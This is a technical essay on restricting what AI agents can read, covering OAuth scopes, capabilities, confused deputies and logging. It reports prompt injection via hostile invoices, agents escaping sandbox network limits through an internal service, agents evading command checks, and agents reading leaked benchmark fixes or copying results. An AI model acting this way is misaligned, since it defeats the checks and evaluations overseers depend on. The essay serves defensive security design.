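By default, the rule doesn't apply to the table's owner or the database administrator, so it doesn't protect a web service that connects under the owner's account. A service that uses one database account for all its customers must specify which customer each query is for, and a mistake there gives access to the wrong rows. The database also doesn't apply the rule when it checks that values are unique, so if a program tries to add invoice number 1042, the error may reveal that another customer already has an invoice with that number.

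Row rules usually leave out forbidden rows without returning an error. This reveals less than a refusal would. But if an agent can't read some invoices, it will report too low a total, and neither it nor Ana will get a warning.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, applies OAuth to the servers that give agents their tools. Supporting it is optional, and its rules are for servers that the harness reaches over the web. A server that runs on Ana's machine and exchanges text directly with the harness should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example from a variable that contains a GitHub token. Whoever created that token set its limits, and the protocol does not narrow them.

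For web servers, the strictest rules concern a token's audience, meaning the server it is for. The harness must name that server, whether or not the authorization server supports resource indicators. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept any other token or pass one on.

The rules on scopes are mostly recommendations. When a harness first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs, and the harness should ask the user for those. If the reply lists no scopes, the harness asks for all the scopes in the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a server's developer can list every scope.

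The agent may later need more access. If it tries to save a file with a token that only permits reading, the server should refuse with a 403 and name the missing scope. The harness then requests a new token with that scope and the ones it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more permissions as new information turns up. But each new token gives the agent at least as much access as the last. If Ana permits writing so that the agent can save one total, it may still have that permission when it opens the next invoice, which could contain hostile instructions.

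### Whether scopes can express a task

All these tools make tokens narrower, but Sharma and colleagues argue that no refinement of scopes will be enough for agents. They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". A scope covers an operator, so if Ana asks her agent to pay Bob 100 dollars, the bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers. If she agrees, the agent can also pay 5,000 dollars to a stranger.

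Finer scopes would have to cover every combination of amount and recipient. Rich Authorization Requests can specify both, but only if someone knows them when Ana consents. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. The agent could ask Ana to approve each call as it comes up, but Sharma and colleagues expect that people who get many such requests will turn on automatic approval.

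Their alternative, PAuth, uses the task itself as the permission:

1. Ana signs the text of her task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code then works out which calls the bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed record that also shows how the value came about.
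4. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the record. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If hostile text makes the agent ask for 301 dollars or a different recipient, Chase asks Ana before doing anything. The agent can't invent a balance, because it can't produce Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using an unneeded tool, or skipping a condition.

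| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks with all details stated | 100 of 100 ran without a question to the user |
| The same tasks in their original wording | 71 of 100 ran without a question |
| Calls that departed from the task | PAuth stopped all 634 |

The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task, depending on the model, and every server involved incurs this cost.

These results are less decisive than they look. Ordinary code compares the expected calls exactly with the real ones, so altered calls should fail whenever the expected calls are right. The uncertain step is translating the task into expected calls. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were favourable, with mostly clear wording and every necessary tool available. Two of them checked the translations by hand and found no errors. "Stopped" means only that the server asked the user, who might still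 approve the call. Each service also has to run a language model and see the full text of the task, so Chase learns that Ana is paying a quarter of her Citi balance.

The argument is also stronger for payments than for reading. Ana's invoices are in a folder whose name she knows in advance, and one authorization_details object can cover all the reads. Choosing a scope is harder when the agent learns from one document which document to read next, as with the problem report from Christodorescu and colleagues that depended on another report. Neither a scope nor PAuth fits that task exactly. PAuth can't predict a value that comes from a file or from a model's interpretation of one, so the server asks the user, which is why 29 of the original tasks needed approval.

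Even a call that matches the task exactly can return more data than the task needs. In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to refund 10 dollars to a friend. PAuth lets it read the user's last ten transactions to find out who sent the money. The refund can go only to the right person, but the agent has seen nine transactions it didn't need.

### When no set of scopes is the smallest

The principle of least privilege suggests that each task has one smallest set of rights. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this on Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which scopes permit which operations. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 APIs. Microsoft's tables cover Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and have 22,305 entries, each linking an operation to the permissions for it.

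Xu compares sets of scopes by what they permit. Let M(s) be the operations that scope s permits. A set of scopes F permits A(F), the union of M(s) for every s in F. F is sufficient for a task that needs the operations T if T ⊆ A(F). One sufficient set is smaller than another if the other permits everything it does and more. A sufficient set is minimal if no sufficient set is smaller.

Two minimal sets can each permit something that the other doesn't. Neither is then smaller, and Xu calls them incomparable. For example, an agent may need to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large tables of data. Two scopes are minimal for this task:

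| What the scope permits | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in total | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| All other operations | 142 | 504 |

The first scope would let the agent delete data in BigQuery. The second wouldn't, but it would let the agent read from many services unrelated to the task. (Xu identifies changes from the type and name of each request, which may be why a read-only scope has 61 of them.) Someone who only wants to limit what the agent reads would probably choose the first scope, since 142 is much less than 504, although these counts don't measure how much data each operation returns. Someone worried about losing data would choose the second.

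Xu generated tasks from the tables, for example by taking all the operations on one kind of item. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had more than one minimal set of permissions, depending on the type of authorization, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. The minimal sets for a task could differ greatly in how many operations they allowed. Editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel requires either a permission that covers 6 operations or one that covers 265, and both are minimal.

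A single score for each permission hides such differences. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, and in the two main types of authorization, the competing minimal sets had the same rating in 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs. In one pair rated 4, one set reached 355 operations and the other 11. But the ratings were also equal for about 61% of pairs in which one set was smaller than the other, so the problem is mainly that four levels are too few, and incomparability adds little.

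The same ambiguity arises when models choose permissions. Xu offered six recent models minimal and larger permission sets for 285 Microsoft tasks and told them to grant as little extra authority as possible. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures (total operations, changes, services and administrative functions) and better on at least one. A test that only checks whether the chosen set is minimal would give nearly all of those decisions full marks.

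How often this matters in practice is unclear. Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, and a real agent's tasks might need different combinations of operations. The Google rate is low, and the 90 affected Google tasks share only 24 distinct groups of competing sets. The tables also leave out which files or records a scope covers. For a task that reads one invoice from Google Drive, they don't show that drive.file is limited to chosen files and drive.readonly isn't. Xu expects that including this detail could only increase the number of incomparable sets.

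One of Xu's results supports MCP's practice of adding scopes as the agent needs them. In 23,448 simulated sequences of Google operations, a program that took the narrowest available scope at each step finished with a minimal set of scopes for the whole sequence at least 98.8% of the time. An agent can still keep rights it no longer needs, but its combined rights rarely exceed what the whole job required.

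Two sets of scopes that are each enough for a task are incomparable if each permits something the other doesn't. A company can fix this by adding a scope that permits only what both sets permit. A token that listed the exact operations the task needs would solve the problem for every such pair, because any set that is enough for the task includes those operations. So for a fixed list of operations, the problem comes from how companies group them into scopes.

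An agent may have several ways to do a task, each requiring different access. Ana's agent could find the exchange rate for her dollar invoice in her private bank statement, where the bank recorded the conversion, or on the central bank's website, which requires internet access. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. Here that is Ana, who knows whether she would rather expose her statement or let the agent go online.

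## Reading through another program

Sandboxes, allowed directories and scoped tokens limit what a program can read directly. But an agent may also be able to call a helper, such as a program that searches its user's mail, and the helper's reply can contain text that the agent is not allowed to open. The information the agent can get therefore depends on the helper's access as well as its own.

### Permission and authority

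*Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis (2006), distinguishes between a program's permission and its authority. Permission is what the program may do with the things it can access directly. Authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to change a system's password file, but Bob can send messages to Alice, a program that has this permission and writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission.

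The example concerns writing, but the distinction, which Miller adapted from earlier work on how information spreads, applies equally to reading. If Alice sends Bob the contents of a file whenever he asks, he has authority to read it. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed mathematical versions.

A program's permissions are easy to look up, but its authority also depends on how other programs behave, and nobody can work out in advance everything an arbitrary program will do. Miller therefore uses upper bounds on authority, which may include access the program never gets but don't leave out any it can get.

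| What one calculates | What one needs to know | If the mailbox is not in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | The program's direct rights | The program may still read it through another program |
| Bound from connections | Everyone's direct rights, and who can contact whom | The program cannot read it |
| Bound from connections and behaviour | The same, and what certain programs pass on | The program cannot read it, if those programs behave as expected |

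The bound from connections assumes that every program passes on everything it can, which is safe but rules out many harmless arrangements. Miller also leaves out covert and side channels, so a missing connection guarantees non-interference only for information that programs send each other openly.

A list of direct rights becomes useless when users follow good practice, even if there is no attacker. Suppose Ana puts a filter between her agent and her mailbox so that the agent receives only messages from customers. A list of programs with permission to read the mailbox now includes the filter but not the agent, even though the agent still reads some of the mail through the filter. Miller raises this objection to Karger and Herbert's proposal to give a security officer such a list.

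### A small graph

Suppose Ana's agent may read her invoices folder and call one helper, which may read her mailbox and fetch web pages:

```
agent   -- reads -->  invoices folder
agent   -- calls -->  helper
helper  -- reads -->  mailbox
helper  -- reads -->  web
```

Let P(x) be the sources that program x can read directly. The sources it can reach, R(x), are those in P(x) together with R(y) for every program y that x can call:

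P(agent) = {folder}

R(helper) = P(helper) = {mailbox, web}

R(agent) = P(agent) ∪ R(helper) = {folder, mailbox, web}

The agent has permission to read only one source directly, but its authority covers three because it can read the others through the helper. In a larger system, an agent's authority can be found by following the arrows from it until they lead to no new sources. The next table shows how changes to the helper affect what the agent can read.

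| Change | Agent's permission | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Folder | Folder, mailbox, web |
| Ana removes the call to the helper | Folder | Folder |
| The helper loses its web access | Folder | Folder, mailbox |
| The helper only says whether a named customer has sent a payment notice | Folder | Folder, and one bit about the mailbox per question |
| The helper gains access to Ana's tax folder | Folder | Folder, mailbox, web, tax folder |

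The agent's permission is the same in every row. If someone widens the helper's access, the agent's authority grows even though nobody has changed the agent's settings.

Narrowing the reply doesn't change the arrows, so the bound from connections still includes all three sources. The smaller result depends on the helper's code. If the helper is a short program that looks for one kind of message and answers yes or no, Ana can check it. If it is a language model that also reads web pages, a hostile page could influence its answer, so the web is still one of the agent's sources. The result also depends on which questions are allowed, because an agent that may ask any yes-or-no question about the mailbox can extract its contents bit by bit, as with the salary in the earlier example.

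Requests carry information as well, so the agent could use this helper's web access to send the invoices out.

### The confused deputy

A helper can also give away access by mistake, as the agent in the GitHub demonstration did. Such a helper is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the original story, which he calls nearly true. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

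1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler to record which language features people used. The record was a file in SYSX, so they gave the compiler the right to write files in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.
4. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
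5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in SYSX and agreed. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had two sets of rights, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which set to use.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't refuse every output file in another directory, because users have good reasons to put output there. It can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may be entitled to write there. Banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose whose rights to use, but some applications needed more than two sets of rights, and some rights didn't involve files. When Hardy last wrote down the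 rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The same mistake can reveal data. Suppose Ana's agent can read only her invoices but can use a conversion service, which runs under her account, to turn a PDF into text. If the agent sends the path of her bank statement, the service opens the file with its own rights and returns the text. The kernel allows this because the service has permission to read the statement.

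### Requests that carry the right to an object

Hardy's solution is for programs to send each other capabilities instead of names. A capability is a reference that nobody can forge, which both identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

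Ana's conversion service could work this way if it accepted only open file handles. The agent could send a handle for march.pdf but not for the bank statement, which it can't open. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "no designation without authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003).

In an object-capability system, where programs can interact only through capabilities, access spreads only along existing connections. A program may start with a capability, receive one from its creator, get one by creating the object itself, or receive one in a message. A program can give another program access to an object only if it already has access to both. So if no chain of capabilities connects the agent to the mailbox, the agent's messages can't create one. On an ordinary desktop, every program Ana starts has access to every file she owns, because it automatically runs with her permissions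 (ambient authority).

A language model only produces text, so a harness built on this principle would have to hold the capabilities itself. It could keep a numbered list of them for each agent and show that list to the model. When the model output a request to read item 3, the harness would look up that item on the agent's list. Capability operating systems keep such lists for their processes, and Miller compares the numbers to Unix file handles.

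#### Objections

Miller and colleagues show how to revoke access granted through a capability, which critics have often argued is impossible. They agree that nobody can take a capability back from its holder, but it can be made useless. Alice gives Bob a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol until Alice switches it off. Redell described this in 1974. The simple version fails if Carol gives Bob a direct reference to herself, so a stricter version also wraps every capability that passes through it. Neither version can withdraw information Bob has already read from the mailbox, so switching off the forwarder only prevents him from reading new mail.

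Capabilities also don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). In the remaining attacks, the attacker influences which reference the deputy chooses without supplying the reference. For example, a conversion service might hold handles to all of Ana's files and choose one according to a number the agent sends. The agent then determines which file the service reads without passing a capability. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions that rule out all such attacks, but concluded that these would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where each value came from prevents the attacks with fewer restrictions. Their proofs cover writing, but the example suggests that reading has the same problem.

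The work of redesign is probably the main reason most software still uses paths and user accounts. Hardy reports that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages. He concludes that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, which means rewriting or wrapping programs that expect to open files by name. He also says that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones and performed very well, though he was its senior architect. Capsicum and WASI show that developers can adopt capabilities for single programs without replacing the operating system.

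### Helpers outside an agent's sandbox

*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness whose helpers include built-in tools, tools from the surrounding application, tools reached through a protocol, other agents and plugin hooks. A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as before each tool call. A sandbox that covers only the agent's shell commands doesn't restrict any of these helpers. An MCP server can therefore return files that the sandbox hides, and a background service that has indexed Ana's files can include text from her bank statement in its search results.

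Agentao has a read-only mode, which refuses tools that change something but allows safe reading and search. This limits damage to Ana's files, but the mode could still allow a mail-search tool, so it doesn't by itself limit what the agent can learn.

Network limits have the same weakness, because a service on an allowed domain may have wider access than the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their sandboxes withheld internet access, but the agents gained it through an internal service they were permitted to use.

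An agent can also use another agent as a helper. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks an agent that handles text messages to read a new one. A request then goes to a second agent, which manages the phone's settings and tries to uninstall an app. The paper's system records these contacts as a graph and blocks the call.

A limit on what an agent can read has to cover the messages it exchanges with other agents as well as the tools it can use. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses one graph to show which agents can message each other and another to show which can request an action such as a payment. An agent that can't request a payment can still pass on what it has read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a tool is both something an agent needs authorization to use and an untrusted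 source of text. If one agent reads the web and messages another, hostile web text can reach the second agent even if it has no web access of its own.

#### Keeping the helper from widening access

One way to stop a helper from widening access is to allow a chain of calls only the rights that every program in it has. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines this for tools as an intersection:

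T(path) = T(v₀) ∩ T(v₁) ∩ … ∩ T(vₖ)

Here T(v) is the set of tools that program v may use. If the same rule covered the sources in Ana's graph, the result would be {folder} ∩ {mailbox, web}, which is empty. The agent would gain no extra access by calling the helper, but the helper could no longer check for payment notices. To allow that check, Ana would have to let the agent read the mailbox directly. A helper with a narrow reply is better here because it gives the agent one fact without the rest of her mail.

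Some helper programs let an agent use a secret without reading it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a broker that makes API calls with a secret key on an agent's behalf and never hands over the key. Because the agent can't read the key, hostile instructions can't make the agent reveal it. Those instructions can still make the agent misuse the broker, so the broker has to check each request.

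Many frameworks for building agents leave such checks to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools a model can call but don't check the values in each call against a policy. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a change that redirected payments to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on a list the model couldn't change. The study concerns actions, not reads, but a mail tool without such a check would similarly open any mailbox the model named, provided the tool had access to it.

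### What AuthorityLens measured

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured authority in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. For each outcome, they used source code and controlled experiments to find the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. The participants were the agent, the user who approves its requests, and any model that reviews them.

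| Setting | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Outcomes the agent can achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user or a reviewing model | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Any of those three Gemini settings with a reviewing model | 552 | 11 |
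| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

In Codex, Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, but it lets the agent achieve another 281 without anyone's approval. Approval rules in these agents mostly determine who has to agree to an action, and do little to reduce what the system can do.

A list of an agent's direct rights is a poor guide to what it can do. For example, OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the main agent's built-in editing tool, but the agent can still run shell commands and call other agents that can run them. It can therefore achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the Build setting. Even Explore, a helper meant for looking through code, can achieve all 537 alone.

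Gemini's Plan setting removes the shell, which eliminates most outcomes but still allows much of the reading. Gemini's Investigator helper can achieve only outcomes that involve the built-in reading tools. Its score corresponds to 69 outcomes, both in Plan and in the other settings without a reviewing model.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents could get around some checks on the text of commands. In Codex, the sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside the project without approval. OpenCode did not sandbox its shell commands, so the agent could delete such files without approval.

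The figures show what is possible in particular versions of the software, not how often it happens or how much harm it does. Any route the researchers missed could only raise the number of possible outcomes. The totals count every outcome equally, so they don't measure how much private data an agent can read. The method also counts a user who approves requests as a full participant, however careless. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts, so the 79 outcomes for Gemini's Default setting may understate what the agent could achieve if Ana clicked "Allow" every time.

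## What a program could read and what it did read

AuthorityLens counts what a coding agent could do, but a single session uses only a small part of that. An agent that is allowed to read Ana's whole home folder might open a dozen files in it. Ana should look at those dozen files to find out whether last week's session leaked her bank details, but she has to consider the whole folder to judge what next week's session might leak.

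### Four sets

Four sets of data describe any run of a program:

- The granted set is everything the policy allows the program to read.
- The reachable set is everything the program can in fact obtain, whether directly, through a helper or because of a fault in the enforcement.
- The read set is what the program obtained in one run.
- The needed set is what the task required.

Ideally all four would be the same. In practice they differ, and each gap has its own cause.

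| Gap | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed enforcement | Data that is reachable but not granted | The folder of credentials that the MCP filesystem server let Claude list |
| Unused rights | Data that is granted but not read | A tax return the agent never opened |
| Unnecessary reading | Data that is read but not needed | A letter the agent opened while looking for an invoice |

The needed set can also extend beyond the granted set, and then the task fails or produces a wrong answer.

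Suppose Ana lets an agent read her documents folder, which holds 40,000 files, and asks what she spent on train tickets last year. The agent opens 120 files and adds up the prices on the nine that are tickets. It has no helpers and the path check works, so the files it can reach are the same as the files it was granted.

Unused rights: 40,000 − 120 = 39,880 files, or 99.7% of the grant

Unnecessary reading: 120 − 9 = 111 files, or 92.5% of what the agent read

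Ana can remove most of the unused rights by granting only last year's folder, without changing how the agent works. The 111 unnecessary reads depend on how the agent searches, but it wasn't necessarily careless. If the tickets are scans with names like scan_0417.pdf, the agent has to open a file to find out whether it is a ticket. The count of nine necessary reads relies on hindsight. A person with the same request and file names might have opened 60 files, and by that standard only about half the agent's reads were excessive. The agent may also have read too little, since the total is wrong if there is a tenth ticket among the files it didn't open.

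### How to find each set

| Set | How to find it | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Read the sandbox rules, allowed directories and token scopes | Faults in enforcement, and files that someone adds later |
| Reachable | Follow the connections to helpers, and attempt forbidden reads | Helpers and routes that nobody thought of |
| Read, on Ana's machine | Trace the program's system calls | Reads by services that were already running, and data the program received at launch |
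| Read, at an online service | Check the service's audit log | Requests the service doesn't log, and which of several programs used a shared token |
| Needed | Judge the task, or repeat it without the item | Alternatives that would have done the job equally well |

The reachable set is the hardest to establish. A successful read proves that the data is reachable, but a failed one rules out only the route it tried. People can also be wrong about whether a program has an internet connection. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three incidents involving six runs and several outside organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. A test connection from inside the environment would probably have revealed the mistake.

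#### Tracing and logs

On Linux, the tool strace records the system calls a program makes. Ana could trace her invoice program like this:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file -o reads.txt total-invoices
```

The option -f includes any programs that total-invoices starts, and %file selects calls that name a file. Two lines of the result might look like this:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/invoices/march.pdf", O_RDONLY) = 3
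openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/bank/statement.pdf", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT
```

The 3 is the number of the handle the program received. ENOENT is the error for a file that doesn't exist or that a sandbox hides. So a trace also shows failed attempts, which can be the first sign of an attack.

This trace shows which files the program opened but not how much of each it read. Ana can trace the read calls too, but a program may instead map a file into its memory and read it there without further calls. A program can also open and read files through a Linux interface called io_uring, which doesn't need a separate system call for each operation, so these operations don't appear in the trace. For a website, the trace shows the server's address but not the content of an encrypted page.

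Finding out what a program read from an online service requires the service's own log. These logs vary in detail, and the most useful entries may be optional. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns this on. A log entry for a mail search may not list the messages the search returned.

An agent's harness usually logs tool calls and their results, which together record the text sent to the model. A system-call trace records the files that programs opened, which can be a much larger set. If the agent searches 40,000 files for the word "ticket", the search program opens them all and perhaps returns 30 lines. Those 30 lines are what the company running the model received. But if an attacker had tampered with the search program, it could have copied all 40,000 files, so an investigation of the program itself has to count every file it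 opened.

#### Testing what a task needs

Logs don't record which reads were necessary. Someone can judge this from the task, or test it by repeating the task without the item that was read. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to agent Skills, which can contain code as well as a written description of a job. One example, a Skill called deep-work, tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read local records, but the Skill also includes instructions to collect network settings and the history of typed commands, and to send data to an outside Telegram account.

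SkillScope checks an action of this kind in four steps:

1. It generates a request that a user of the Skill might make.
2. It runs the Skill and checks whether the request covers the action.
3. It runs the Skill again with the action removed or disabled.
4. It checks whether the second run still carries out the essential steps and achieves the user's goal.

SkillScope classifies a sensitive action as over-privileged if the request doesn't cover it or if the task succeeds without it. The same action can therefore be over-privileged for one request but not for another. For example, the agent needs to send data if a user asks it to send a report to a colleague.

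Removing one item at a time can give misleading results. Suppose two of Ana's files contain the exchange rate for her dollar invoice. The agent can convert the amount if either file is removed, so the test classes both as unnecessary, but it can't if both are removed. A task may therefore have several smallest needed sets, much as Xu found several minimal sets of scopes for one task.

### Past runs and future runs

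A complete log of a finished run's reads is enough to determine what may have leaked. If the log shows no read of Ana's private key, for example, she has no reason to replace it. The log is much less useful for predicting what the next run might leak.

Suppose two agents have each totalled invoices in 50 sessions, and their identical logs show that they opened only invoices. The first agent's sandbox contains only the invoices folder, while the second can read Ana's entire home folder, including her bank statement. Neither has leaked the statement, but only the second could have read it.

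The files an agent can reach limit what it can leak in the future. In session 51, both agents receive an invoice with a hidden instruction to open the bank statement. If the model follows the instruction, the first agent gets the error "No such file or directory" and the second gets the statement. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the logs, which were the same for both agents.

#### Fixes left in SWE-bench repositories

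SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, gives an agent an old version of a software project and a description of a bug. The agent has to fix the bug without seeing the fix that the project's programmers later made. In 2025, it emerged that some of the test's repositories still contained later commits, including those fixes, where an agent could read them. The maintainers had written code to remove this history, but it missed some, and they have since corrected the code.

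Logs helped identify which past results this had affected. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed transcripts from 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the test. It found two in which OpenAI's o3 solved the task after fetching a newer version of the code from the web, and none for the other four models it examined. NIST also searched for agents that had viewed later commits.

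In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) then measured how later commits affected scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a related test with 731 public tasks. They ran each model five times on the original repositories and compared the scores with those from cleaned copies, which had the same files but no later history. They also searched the logs of solved tasks for a "git show" command that displayed the commit containing the fix.

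| Model | Score with later history | Score without it | Tasks solved after displaying the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 4.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 5.33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 4.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | 0.21% |

Opus 4.6's score fell by more than the log count. Gupta and colleagues describe that count as a lower bound, because it misses other commands that show the same change and later commits that hint at it. GPT-5.4's score fell by less than the log count. Some of the runs in which it read the fix would probably have succeeded anyway. Most other models' scores hardly changed, although those models could read the same history.

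*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar fault in a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The preparation code removed later history from Python projects but not from the others, and agents could use reference numbers in the task descriptions to find the fixes. After a proper cleanup, none of the eight models tested scored higher than before, and Opus 4.7 scored 8.0 points lower.

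Even with later commits removed, an agent may find the same fix elsewhere. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history of bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages, and found the original fix with a single query. It could also have found the fix through a web search. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, blocks both routes in its stricter tests. It replaces the repository's history with a single commit and allows network access only to sites that distribute software packages. Agents then can't use some of the tools they would have in real work, which is one reason Cursor prefers tests based on code that was never public.

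#### A reproduction study that relied on traces

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 48 social science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. The agents weren't supposed to see the results or the original code. In early versions of the experiment, agents that had access to the results often copied them.

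In the final version, each agent worked in a folder that contained its instructions, empty tables to fill in and a link to the data. The paper and the original code were elsewhere on the same machine. The instructions prohibited the agent from reading anything outside its folder, and the researchers restricted web access as far as each harness's settings allowed. They then checked compliance afterwards:

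1. A program extracted every full file path and web address from the record of the run and sorted them into permitted and forbidden.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the record and reported possible violations.
3. The researchers inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated those in which they found a leak.

The model flagged too many runs, so the inspection by hand was necessary. In a separate check for results typed directly into the code instead of calculated from the data, it classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as doubtful. The clean runs had an average grade of 3.03 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the doubtful ones 2.55. If the doubtful runs had mostly copied the true results, they would probably have scored higher. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the reported results come from genuine reimplementation.

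The question concerns finished runs, so the read set is the right one to examine, but the conclusion depends on how complete the records are. A scan for full paths misses a relative path such as ../paper.pdf, or one that a script builds as it runs. The language model might detect these in the script, and system-call tracing would have recorded the files. A sandbox containing only the work folder and the data would have prevented such reads. Repeating a run corrects a contaminated result but doesn't stop the next agent from opening the paper.

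### What 300 clean runs prove

People often have to judge an agent by its record. Suppose an agent has read no secrets in 300 runs. If each run independently has a probability p of including such a read, the probability of a clean record over n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

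For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 300, it gives a limit of about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, 300 runs would have included at least one such read more than 95% of the time. The true rate could still be 0.9%, in which case a company that runs the agent 1,000 times a day would have about nine such reads a day.

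| Runs without a secret read | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Serious incidents can be very rare. In the review that Willison quotes, six of 141,006 runs were involved in incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no incidents almost 99% of the time. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 70,000 runs without an incident.

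The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble them. If an agent totals the same ten sets of invoices 30 times each, those 300 runs provide much less evidence than runs on 300 different sets would. A new model, a new tool or a changed instruction can also make past runs a poor guide to future ones.

Gupta and colleagues estimated that leaked history added 0.01 points to the SWE-Bench Pro score of Qwen3.5 27B, a small open model. When they told the model to inspect a file's history before editing the file, the estimate rose to 11.79 points. The later commits were reachable in both settings. Each setting had 3,655 runs, five for each of the 731 tasks. If no run in the first setting had read the later commits, the upper limit on the rate of such reads would have been about 0.08%, but that limit would not have applied once the instructions changed.

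#### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three breaks down completely if an attacker chooses the next input. The rate p is an average over the inputs that the agent normally receives:

p = Σ q(x) × p(x)

Here q(x) is how often input x occurs, and p(x) is the probability that the agent reads a secret when given x. An attacker looks for the input with the highest p(x), even if that input is rare in normal use.

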